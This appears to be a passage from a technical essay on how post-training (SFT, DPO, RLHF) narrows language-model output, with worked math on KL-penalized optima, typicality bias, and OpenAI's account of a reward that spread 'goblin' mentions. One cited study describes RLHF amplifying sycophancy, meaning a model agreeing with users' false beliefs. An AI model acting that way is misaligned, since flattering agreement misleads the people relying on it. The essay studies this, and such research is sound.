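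They also measured OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series, at each stage of training. The error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, so DPO's share was much larger than in Think. Choosing between labelled options is very different from writing a story, but the comparison shows that a finding from one model and one measure may not apply to others.

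Jang and colleagues also found that error rose from 0.20 in the base Mistral 7B to 0.45 in the tuned version. Its developer describes the tuning as SFT without RLHF. If that description is complete, a model can become much narrower with no preference training of its own. Extra training alone did not narrow Qwen2.5. A version trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203. The version tuned to follow instructions reached 0.540.

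### Chat templates

The prompt can also narrow the output. *The Price of Format* (2025), by Yun and colleagues, found that diversity falls with chat templates, the fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the chatbot's answer should begin. Janus had similarly found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even random numbers when the prompt looked like a Python programming session, but much less even ones when the same code appeared inside a chat. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, "Sure! Happy to help." had a comparable effect on a base model. If a stage-by-stage study uses the template only with the tuned models, the template's effect will therefore look like an effect of the stage that introduced it, normally SFT.

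But templates can't explain everything, because the error also grew when Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They took the difference between OLMo 2's weights before and after SFT, multiplied it by a factor α and added it to the base model. The error was 0.236 with α at 0, which leaves the base model unchanged, 0.317 with α at 1, which applies the full change, and 0.410 with α at 1.25, which exaggerates it.

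The template's markers are probably a cue for habits that the model learned during SFT and preference training. They have little effect on a model until it has been trained on many thousands of assistant-style answers that follow them, so it may be misleading to treat the template and training as competing explanations.

### Fine-tuning in either direction

SFT appears to be the main cause of narrowing in Olmo 3, but imitation does not inherently narrow a model. Skobelev and colleagues argue this using collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If people answer a survey question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, the probability that two of their answers match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For a model that splits 70 to 30, it is 0.58. Dividing the model's probability by the human one gives a ratio of 0.71. A ratio below 1 means that the model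 is more varied than people are, and a ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse.

Training on a small sample can push the ratio either way. Suppose people are evenly split, and a model trained on a few answers ends up at 60 to 40, with "yes" ahead in some training runs and "no" in others. The average across runs matches the even split, but two answers from the same run match each other with a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Random error of this kind always increases repetition. A systematic error can reduce it, as with the model that splits 70 to 30 when people split 90 to 10.

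Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap can't be large once a model has learned its target well. If p is the distribution of human answers, q the model's and C the collision probability, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q).

With a KL divergence of 0.01, for instance, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

To test this on real data, they fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the four began with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and all four came close to 1 with enough data. On programming problems, where the measure was similarity instead of exact identity, the models began with ratios of 0.74 to 1.64, some below the human level of 1 and some above it. Fine-tuning moved them towards 1.

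SFT makes a model's output roughly as varied as the examples it is trained on. Fine-tuning on human survey answers made most of these chat models more varied, but Olmo 3 became less varied after training on millions of solutions from two models. Results from surveys and code are weak evidence about literary style, but the principle should hold there too.

Whether DPO narrows or widens a model's output also depends on the data. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) uses DPO to bring back valid answers that post-training has made rare. The method samples answers from both the base model and the tuned one, has the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers, filters the results for safety and quality, and builds preference pairs from them. When DPO narrows a model, the narrowing is therefore partly due to which answers were preferred in the pairs.

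### Habits inherited through SFT

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples often come from models that have already had preference training, which makes the boundary between the two stages much less useful for identifying which one narrows a model's output.

Suppose raters slightly prefer a certain phrase, and preference training raises its rate in one chatbot from 1 to 5 uses per 10,000 words. Another company then uses that chatbot's answers as SFT examples for a new base model, and the new model's rate also rises from 1 to 5 during SFT. The rate then stays at 5 through DPO on pairs that don't favour the phrase. A stage-by-stage count would correctly show that the new model picked up the phrase during SFT and not during its own preference training, but the phrase would still be rare without the first company's raters.

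Something like this may have happened in Olmo 3, since all the models that supplied its SFT examples had already been post-trained. The 62% loss in Think could reflect the use of only two teachers, as Karouzos and colleagues suggest, or narrow habits that each teacher had already acquired. Their comparison cannot separate these explanations, and they recommend testing changes to the data directly. The same uncertainty applies to Mistral, because SFT without RLHF can still pass on the effects of another developer's RLHF. This can also happen within a single company, as it did with OpenAI's goblins.

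Inheritance partly protects the second premise, because a habit that appears at SFT may still have originated in preferences. It also weakens the premise, because if those preferences belonged to another model's raters, the habit is not evidence about the reward that trained the model being used. A chatbot's mannerisms might therefore reflect a competitor's reward model instead of its own company's.

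### What it takes to blame one stage

Tracing a habit to a training stage takes more than counting it before and after. The researcher also has to know what the stage consisted of, which outsiders did not know about text-davinci-002, and use the same prompts, template and sampling settings for every checkpoint. The count has to be of the habit in question, because a model's traits don't all change together. Sun, Conmy and Engels report in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in the Instruct version of Olmo 3 became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. A general loss of variety at SFT therefore doesn't show that a particular phrase, or the frequent use of lists, arose there.

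The next step is to change one stage of training and keep the others fixed. Shen and colleagues did this for image generators, and Zhang and colleagues did it for bold type and lists. A similar experiment for a word such as "nuanced" would take two copies of one base model and put one through SFT on answers written by people and the other through SFT on answers from a chatbot that overuses the word. Two copies of each resulting model would then go through DPO, one on ordinary comparisons and the other on pairs whose winners were chosen by coin toss.

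If "nuanced" became more common only after training on the ordinary comparisons, the preferences would be responsible, although they might have favoured something that tends to appear with the word rather than the word itself. If it was common in every model that had learned from the chatbot, whatever the comparisons, those models would have inherited the habit, and its origin would lie in the chatbot's own training. If it also rose after the coin tosses in the models that had learned from people, something other than the judges' choices would have to be the cause, such as the vocabulary of the answers in the pairs.

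Researchers can also predict the effect of the comparisons before training, which takes less compute. Sun and colleagues did this for values in Olmo 3. They measured how closely the difference in the model's internal activity between the two answers in each DPO pair aligned with the activity associated with each value. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the changes DPO produced. If the same method worked for words and formatting, researchers could trace a change at DPO to the preference data without running every version of the experiment.

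## How a slight preference becomes a fixed habit

In the rating experiment, people chose the version with more stock words only 52.4% of the time, but "nuanced" became about eighty times as common after tuning. Preference training could produce this gap because its objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

### The optimum of the KL-penalized objective

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short proof of what its solution looks like. Dividing the objective by β doesn't move the maximum, and for one prompt x it leaves

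E[r(x, y)/β + log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)],

where the average is over the answers y that the model in training, π, gives. The first two terms together are the logarithm of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing that product by its sum over all answers, Z(x), turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective now equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z(x), so it can raise the objective only by lowering the KL divergence. That divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

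The ideal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares this to updating a belief, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. DPO aims for the same solution.

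Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Suppose two answers, A and B, differ only in that A contains more stock words, and 52.4% of raters choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.96), which is about 2.6. With β at 0.02, it multiplies them by about 120. If A made up 1% of the reference model's answers and B the other 99%, A's share would rise to 2.6% with β at 0.1 and to 55% with β at 0.02.

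Repeated rounds of training have the same effect as a smaller β. Five rounds could each use the same reward, a β of 0.1, and the previous round's model as the reference. Each round would then multiply the odds by 2.6, which over five rounds again gives about 120.

These figures describe an ideal that real training doesn't reach. The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training continues until no improvement is possible. Developers often stop earlier, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the effect without removing it. Training also acts only on answers the model samples, so it may miss a rare answer with a high reward. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

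The formula also magnifies errors in measuring the preference. The 52.4% estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 49.2% to 55.6%. With β at 0.02, the low end would cut the odds to a fifth, and the high end would multiply them by about 77,000. Amplification could therefore explain the rise of "nuanced", but the rating experiment is too imprecise to show that it does.

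### From two answers to a habit

Many different answers can share a habit, and their rewards differ for many reasons, but the formula extends to this case. Training multiplies the odds that an answer shows the habit by the average of exp(r/β) among the reference model's answers that show it, divided by the same average among those that don't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove an equivalent result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and apply it to a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs.

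Because the average is taken over exponentiated rewards, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose every answer without a certain feature has a reward of 0. Among answers with the feature, 90% have a reward of −0.1 and 10% have a reward of 0.5, for an average of −0.04. With β at 1, training makes the feature slightly rarer, but with β at 0.1, it multiplies the feature's odds by about 15. A researcher who compared only average rewards would expect the feature to become rarer in both cases.

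A feature that the reference model never produces stays absent at the optimum because there is nothing to multiply, and one that it nearly always produces has little room to grow. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization amplifies biases but does not create them, so the biases must come from the reward. In their experiments, the reward often favoured agreement over correction, and whether it did so predicted whether agreement would rise or fall.

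*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight tendency towards longer answers in the preference data.

### Typicality bias

Raters may also have a general preference for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They point to psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. As a measure of familiarity they use the probability that a base model gives to a text, and they write the reward as

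r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer, even when all of them are equally good.

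To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other would be preferred about 59% of the time.

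Suppose the reference model gives one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which raises the odds of the first joke over the second from 1.5 to about 15 and the first joke's share to 94%.

However, this example probably exaggerates the effect. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the difference per token is a hundredth of the total difference, so the exponent would be 1.057 and the first joke's share would be only about 61%. The measured bias could still matter a great deal for broader differences in style, since an advantage of one standard deviation in typicality would multiply an answer's odds by about 33 at the same β.

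How much of α reflects bias is also uncertain. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be easier for a base model to predict. In that case, some of the apparent preference for familiar text would be a preference for good writing. The researchers also tested five base models on four more datasets and found that the models rated the preferred answer as more likely in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. But these pairs were not matched for correctness, and GPT-4 judged the ones in UltraFeedback, so the results don't settle the question. If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons won't remove it because, as Skobelev and colleagues note, even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it.

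Some reward models may favour the style of particular model families, rather than typical text in general. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how likely each answer was under one model compared with several others. Some reward models' scores rose with an answer's relative likelihood under Llama, Qwen or Gemma models. They may have learned this preference from popular preference datasets, which contain many answers from these families.

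Typicality bias should make writing more predictable during preference training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through SFT and DPO. They had the models write short stories at each stage and used the other family's base model to measure how surprising each token was. After SFT, the stories were 9.2% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24.9% less for Zephyr. After DPO, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%, so by this measure DPO did not make the stories more predictable. Typicality bias may still have operated during DPO, but it does not seem to have been the main cause of predictable writing in these two families.

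The same models also compared pairs of each other's stories and chose the better one. The trained models' preference for the more predictable story had grown by less than one percentage point. But the experiment used only ten prompts, so the increase could be as large as 2.7 points on an average pair. By the formula above, even a preference of that size could become a strong habit, so this result can't rule out a bias large enough to matter.

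### Variety the model still holds

If training has concentrated a model on the most likely answer to a request, changing the request should change which answer is most likely. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, is based on this idea. In their blog post about the method, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all tell the same joke about coffee. With verbalized sampling, a user instead asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and the most likely reply is a set of different jokes.

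The table shows the average variety of several models' writing, measured as mean embedding distance and given as a percentage.

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain in variety comes from asking for several answers at once, which leads a model to avoid repeating itself. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks for a list of answers with their probabilities, did about as well as asking for a plain list of all the answers, or slightly worse. The probabilities made more difference when people rated the variety of stories on a scale from 1 to 4. Stories written one at a time scored 2.74, those from a list scored 2.76, and those from a list with probabilities scored 3.06.

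Zhang, Yu and colleagues also followed the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 through its training. The base model's poems had a variety of 45.4%. With ordinary requests, this fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT removed more variety, but DPO nearly halved what was left. With verbalized sampling, variety stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, the model showed about two thirds of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling and less than a quarter with ordinary requests.

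This suggests that much of the variety survives training and that training mainly changes a model's default answer. A test with US states supports this. When asked to name one, a model answered California 95% of the time. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a list of states with probabilities, its average figures were close to how often each state appears in a large public collection of pretraining text. But being able to list these probabilities doesn't mean a model will answer at those rates. Jang and colleagues found that tuned models often fail to choose between options at the rates they were told to use.

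Prompting doesn't recover all of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes replacing some of a tuned model's layers with the corresponding layers from its pretrained version. This made answers to open-ended questions more varied with little loss of accuracy, even when the model was already prompted with verbalized sampling. Some of the missing variety therefore seems to depend on weights that post-training changed.

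### Mode collapse by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even perfect training would often produce mode collapse, because the optimum is itself concentrated. Researchers often blame the collapse on faults in training, such as a model trying too few kinds of answers. The paper describes 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1, which corresponds to a preference of only 52.5%, multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the optimum still gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. In practice, though, an answer with odds of one in 10⁴³ will never appear.

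When two answers have the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more common. In one simulation, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75, and one that started out about a seventh as likely had a reward of 1. The two become equally common when β is about 0.13. The familiar answer dominates at higher values of β and the better one at lower values. A model would give both regularly only within a narrow range around 0.13.

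GX-Chen and colleagues then changed the objective so that its optimum gives every good answer the same probability. They set a quality threshold and raised the rewards of the rarer answers above it by just enough to cancel their lower starting probability. With little change to the algorithm, language models and models that design molecules produced more varied output with no loss of quality. This is good evidence that the objective caused much of the narrowing in these tasks, since the narrowing would presumably have continued if the optimizer were at fault.

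In practice, training can also make the output narrower than the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that an answer's update is proportional to the product of its current probability and its advantage over the average reward. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers 40% and 30% of the time and a bad one the remaining 30%. If the good answers score 1 and the bad one 0, the average is 0.7 and both good answers have an advantage of 0.3. Their updates are 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the more common one gains more although it is no better. The KL penalty works against this, but prevents it only if the penalty is strong enough.

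### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a minority preference almost vanishes from a model's output. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough to cause this. The preferred answer has a slightly higher reward, so a model that only maximizes reward gives it every time.

With the penalty, the model exactly matches people's preferences when β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often. If 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, the model then recommends tea 70% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that to more than 99%, even though the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly.

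An unbalanced reference model can also outweigh a majority preference. If it recommends coffee 99 times for every time it recommends tea, the trained model would recommend tea only about 2% of the time, even with β at 1 and 70% of people preferring tea. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model very often gave nearly all the probability to one of the two. They suspect this is partly an effect of length, because every extra token lowers the probability of an exact wording. If so, we can infer little about opinions or styles from the imbalance, since a longer answer can also be worded in many more ways.

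Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the output match the reward model's preferences. But dropping the penalty also removes the pull towards fluent text, and the smaller of their two models began to produce nonsense. They therefore applied the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in the other, compared with standard RLHF.

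Whether a chatbot should match preferences in this way is debatable. Someone who asks what to drink is probably happiest with the more popular suggestion, even if thousands of other users get the same one. The case for matching is stronger for style, because people who read many answers notice when the style repeats.

### Biased rewards, hard optimization and ties

Preference training can therefore make an answer dominant in three ways. The table illustrates them with two metaphors for time, a river and a thief.

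| Cause | Reference model | Reward | β | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased reward | River 50%, thief 50% | River 0.2 higher, though people like both equally | 0.1 | River 88%, thief 12% |
| Fair reward, optimized hard | River 50%, thief 50% | River 0.096 higher, because 52.4% of people choose it | 0.02 | River 99%, thief 1% |
| Tie broken by the reference model | River 45%, thief 5%, poor metaphors 50% | River and thief equal, poor metaphors far lower | Low enough to remove the poor metaphors | River 90%, thief 10% |

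Only the first case involves a reward bias. In the second, the scores correctly reflect people's choices, but the low β makes the model produce the slightly preferred option almost every time. In the third, the river and the thief receive the same reward. The river's share doubles because training removes the poor metaphors and the reference model already produced the river more often than the thief. Typicality bias is an example of the first case if familiar text is no better for readers, and of the second if readers find it more useful.

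If preference training caused the yellow tint, it could have done so in any of these ways. The reward may have overrated warm colours, or viewers may have slightly preferred them. Or the generator's best pictures may already have tended to be warm, and training mostly removed the bad ones. In that case, the second premise, that preference training caused the convergence, would still be true, but the third, that the reward favoured the feature, would be false.

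The finished outputs alone can't distinguish these causes. Counterfactual pairs can show whether the reward is biased, meaning that it favours a feature more than people do. If the cause is a tie, the reward should not differ within such pairs, and retraining with a lower β should leave the ratio between the tied answers roughly unchanged.

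## Tracing a habit back to a reward signal

A developer that suspects one of its rewards caused a habit can check the scores that reward assigned. OpenAI did this for its models' habit of mentioning goblins, and its April 2026 account is probably the most detailed public record of a habit traced to a reward.

### The goblin investigation

After users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began to check the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming at the time, since a single "little goblin" in an answer does no harm.

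The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that creature words were especially common among users who had selected the optional "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions called for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

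The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. It compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it didn't directly explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of them during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The habit had apparently spread beyond the Nerdy setting. Reusing the model's outputs for training could then strengthen it. Rewarded answers contained goblins, goblins became more common in later outputs, and some of those outputs became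 SFT examples. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many goblins and gremlins, and a further search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training and used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, the company added a written instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

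Only the early steps would have been open to an outsider.

| Step | What it required | Possible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the rise between versions | Answers from successive models | Yes, by sending each version the same requests |
| Linking it to Nerdy | Answers with and without the personality | Yes, while users could still select it |
| Measuring Nerdy's share of all mentions | ChatGPT's traffic | No |
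| Finding the reward | Training outputs and their scores | No |
| Showing the spread to other settings | Outputs from many points in training | No |
| Finding goblins in the SFT data | The SFT data | No |

An outsider could therefore have learned that mentions of goblins were increasing and that they were common in the Nerdy setting. Both facts would also fit a model that was only following instructions to be playful.

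### What the account leaves open

Creature words went with higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. That percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and the company didn't publish the number of datasets, though it could easily have done so. Both 16 datasets out of 21 and 160 out of 210 would give 76.2%. With 21 datasets, a reward unrelated to creature words would reach at least this share about one time in 75, which is not very rare if the company checked dozens of reward signals and picked the one that stood out. With 210, chance would not be a plausible explanation. The growth of the habit during training makes a fluke unlikely either way.

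The outputs in the comparison were also not counterfactual pairs, so they could differ in more than the goblin. The answer with a goblin was probably also the more playful one. Since the reward was meant to favour playfulness, it may have scored the goblin answers higher for their tone rather than for the goblins. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which may well be right. But it doesn't report checking this by replacing each goblin metaphor with an equally playful one about, say, a broken toaster, and scoring the answers again.

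OpenAI's account also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. The preference could have come from human raters, from a language model acting as a judge, or from the wording of the judge's criteria, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it built the reward. The company concedes that the habit "may have started earlier" than GPT-5.1, and some users had apparently noticed goblins by April 2025. An older habit would be compatible with the company's explanation, because preference training amplifies what a model already produces. In that case, the reward would explain why goblins became more common but not why they first appeared.

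Bogdanovici's blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists other gaps, including absolute rates, confidence intervals, and how much the Nerdy instructions, the reward and the SFT data each contributed to the effect. Without absolute rates, a rise of 175% could mean going from 4 mentions per million words to 11, or from 400 to 1,100. The most useful missing result is a comparison of two otherwise identical training runs, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. Because the company removed the reward and filtered the data at about the same time, a later model without goblins wouldn't show which measure had worked.

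Despite these gaps, the second premise, that preference training caused the convergence, has good support. Goblin outputs received higher reward scores, and goblin mentions rose as training went on. The third premise, that the reward favoured the feature itself, is likely true but less certain because of the toaster problem.

### Estimating a preference from a change in frequency

Outsiders who can't see the scores might still try to work backwards from the outputs. Since the optimum of preference training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(reward difference/β), the reward difference follows from the change in the odds:

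r(A) − r(B) = β · ln(odds of A over B after training / odds before training).

If this worked in practice, the size of a habit would measure the strength of the reward behind it, as the fourth premise requires.

The word "nuanced" is a good test because there is a measured preference to compare it with. It became about 85 times as common after tuning in the Llama models that Juzek and Ward studied. For a word this rare, the odds rise by almost the same factor as the frequency. The logarithm of 85 is 4.44, so the reward difference would be 0.44 with β at 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, judges would prefer an answer with "nuanced" to an equally good one without it about 61% of the time. People in the rating experiment chose the passages with more stock words only 52.4% of the time.

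The gap is larger than it looks, because at the same β a preference of 52.4% would make the word only 2.6 times as common.

An estimate of this kind is valid only under strict conditions:

- The "before" model is the reference model.
- The outsider knows β.
- Training came close to its optimum.
- A single reward was at work.
- The reward favoured the habit itself and not something that tends to accompany it.

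#### The wrong starting point

The 85-fold rise is measured from the base model to the finished one, but the reference model for DPO is the model after SFT. If SFT had already raised "nuanced" from 0.6 to 20 uses per million words, DPO would have needed to raise it only from 20 to 51.4, a factor of 2.6. At a β of 0.1, that implies a preference of 52.4%, which is what the experiment measured. A different figure for SFT would imply a different preference, and nobody outside Meta can check the figure because the company released no checkpoint from between the two stages.

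The formula also returns a reward even when none was used in training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, one can treat any model as the result of training any other model on some reward. They calculate the reward that would turn Gemma, a Google model, into Llama, a Meta model, although no such training took place. This calculated reward is a legitimate way to describe how the two models differ, but it isn't evidence that any reward was used in training.

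For example, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how trained habits carry over between contexts, describes a dataset meant to teach a model to mention goblins. The researchers had a small Qwen model answer 10,000 user messages under a shortened version of the Nerdy instructions, with an added order to always include a goblin. They kept only the answers that mentioned one. A model that learned the habit from these examples would have learned it by imitation alone, but someone who calculated its rewards by comparing it with its earlier version would find a large reward for goblins.

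#### An unknown β

The assumed β of 0.1 is reasonable for Llama, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family, gives that value as its DPO setting. Most companies publish no value, and the plausible range is wide. *Pre-DPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of DPO, tried values from 0.005 to 1.0 to find the best β for ordinary DPO. The table shows what an 85-fold rise would imply across that range.

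| β | Reward difference | Implied preference for the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 50.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 52.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 60.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 90.2% |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 98.8% |

So the same habit could come from a preference too small to measure or from a nearly unanimous one. An outsider who doesn't know β can learn at most that the preference was above 50%.

Even a published β can be misleading. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model of that name, gives a value of 5, but its version of DPO divides β by the number of tokens in the answer, so the penalty is much weaker than a β of 5 would be in ordinary DPO. It is equivalent to 0.01 for a 500-token answer and 0.1 for a 50-token answer. Length matters in ordinary DPO too, because an answer's log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. *LaSeR* (2025) plots this sum for 32 solutions to one mathematics problem, and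 the longer solutions tended to end up with higher values. Someone comparing a long answer with a short one could therefore mistake an effect of length for a preference for a style.

Repeated training also lowers the effective β. NVIDIA's *Model Information* describes several rounds of training for Llama 3.2, each with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. At a factor of 2.6 per round, an 85-fold rise would take between four and five rounds. A preference of 52.4% could therefore have produced the whole rise without SFT examples written by other models. But this assumes that each round starts where the last one stopped, and the published descriptions don't make clear whether Llama's did.

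#### Other rewards and unfinished training

Rejection sampling means generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the best, which then serve as SFT examples. In Llama 3, a reward model did some of this selection. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that 18.8% of the multilingual SFT data came from rejection sampling and only 2.4% from human annotators. A preference for certain words could therefore enter through SFT as well as DPO, and β describes only the pressure from DPO.

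When a model is trained on several rewards, the formula can recover at most their weighted sum. OpenAI's models were trained on many, including the Nerdy reward. If another reward had penalized whimsy in ordinary answers, how often the models mentioned goblins would have reflected the balance between the two, and a strong bias in one of them might not have been visible in the output.

Unlike repeated training, unfinished training makes the estimated reward difference too small. If a model has moved only halfway to the optimum in log-odds, the true difference is twice the estimate. Developers do stop early on purpose. *Olmo 3* varied the learning rate and the amount of preference data because performance rose up to a point and then got worse.

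#### Words and passages

The 61% and the 52.4% also measure different things. The 61% is an estimate for a single word, while the 52.4% comes from an experiment in which people compared whole passages that differed in many words. On Juzek and Ward's scale for scoring the passages, one "nuanced" is worth 8.3 points, but the two versions of a passage differed by only 5.5 points on average, so most pairs must have differed in other words.

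If, say, four stock words contributed equally to the 52.4% preference, each would account for a reward difference of only 0.024. At a β of 0.1, that would make each word about 1.3 times as common, even further from the 85-fold rise. In the few pairs that contained "nuanced", people mostly chose the version without it, so the formula would predict that the word became rarer.

A reward for cautious, balanced answers could lead a model to use "nuanced" more often, if such answers tend to contain the word. An outsider can't tell from word counts alone whether training rewarded that kind of answer or the word itself.

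The count is also uncertain. If the base model wrote "nuanced" once, as the rate of 0.6 per million suggests, the usual 95% range for the expected count runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. With β at 0.1, the implied preference could be from 57% to 69%. Juzek and Ward also chose the word because its use had risen the most of all the words they counted, and the largest of many noisy increases is usually an overestimate.

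The formula may still be correct, but an outsider who doesn't know the starting point, the effective β or the number of rounds can adjust them until almost any preference fits. For that outsider, the size of a habit is very weak evidence of the strength of the reward, so the fourth premise can't be used in practice.

### The concentration of goblins in the Nerdy setting

A similar calculation can be done for goblins. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the traffic but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is 26.7 times the average rate. All other responses made up 97.5% of the traffic and contained 33.3% of the mentions, or about 0.34 times the average. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The reward applied only in the Nerdy setting. If it accounted for all of that difference, a β of 0.1 would imply a preference of 61%, similar to the one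 for "nuanced".

But the two groups of responses also differed in their instructions. A model told to be nerdy and playful would presumably mention goblins more often even if no reward had favoured them. The users differed too, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more often about fantasy games.

OpenAI's tracking suggests that the reward may have contributed very little to the ratio, because goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. Suppose that before training on the Nerdy reward, there was 1 mention per million words in ordinary answers and 78 in Nerdy ones. If training tripled both rates, they would be 3 and 234, and the ratio would still be 78. If the proportional increases were similar throughout, the ratio came almost entirely from the instructions and the users, although the reward caused the rise in both groups. This is only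 a rough inference, because the tracking used samples from training rather than ChatGPT's traffic, and earlier models may have behaved differently.

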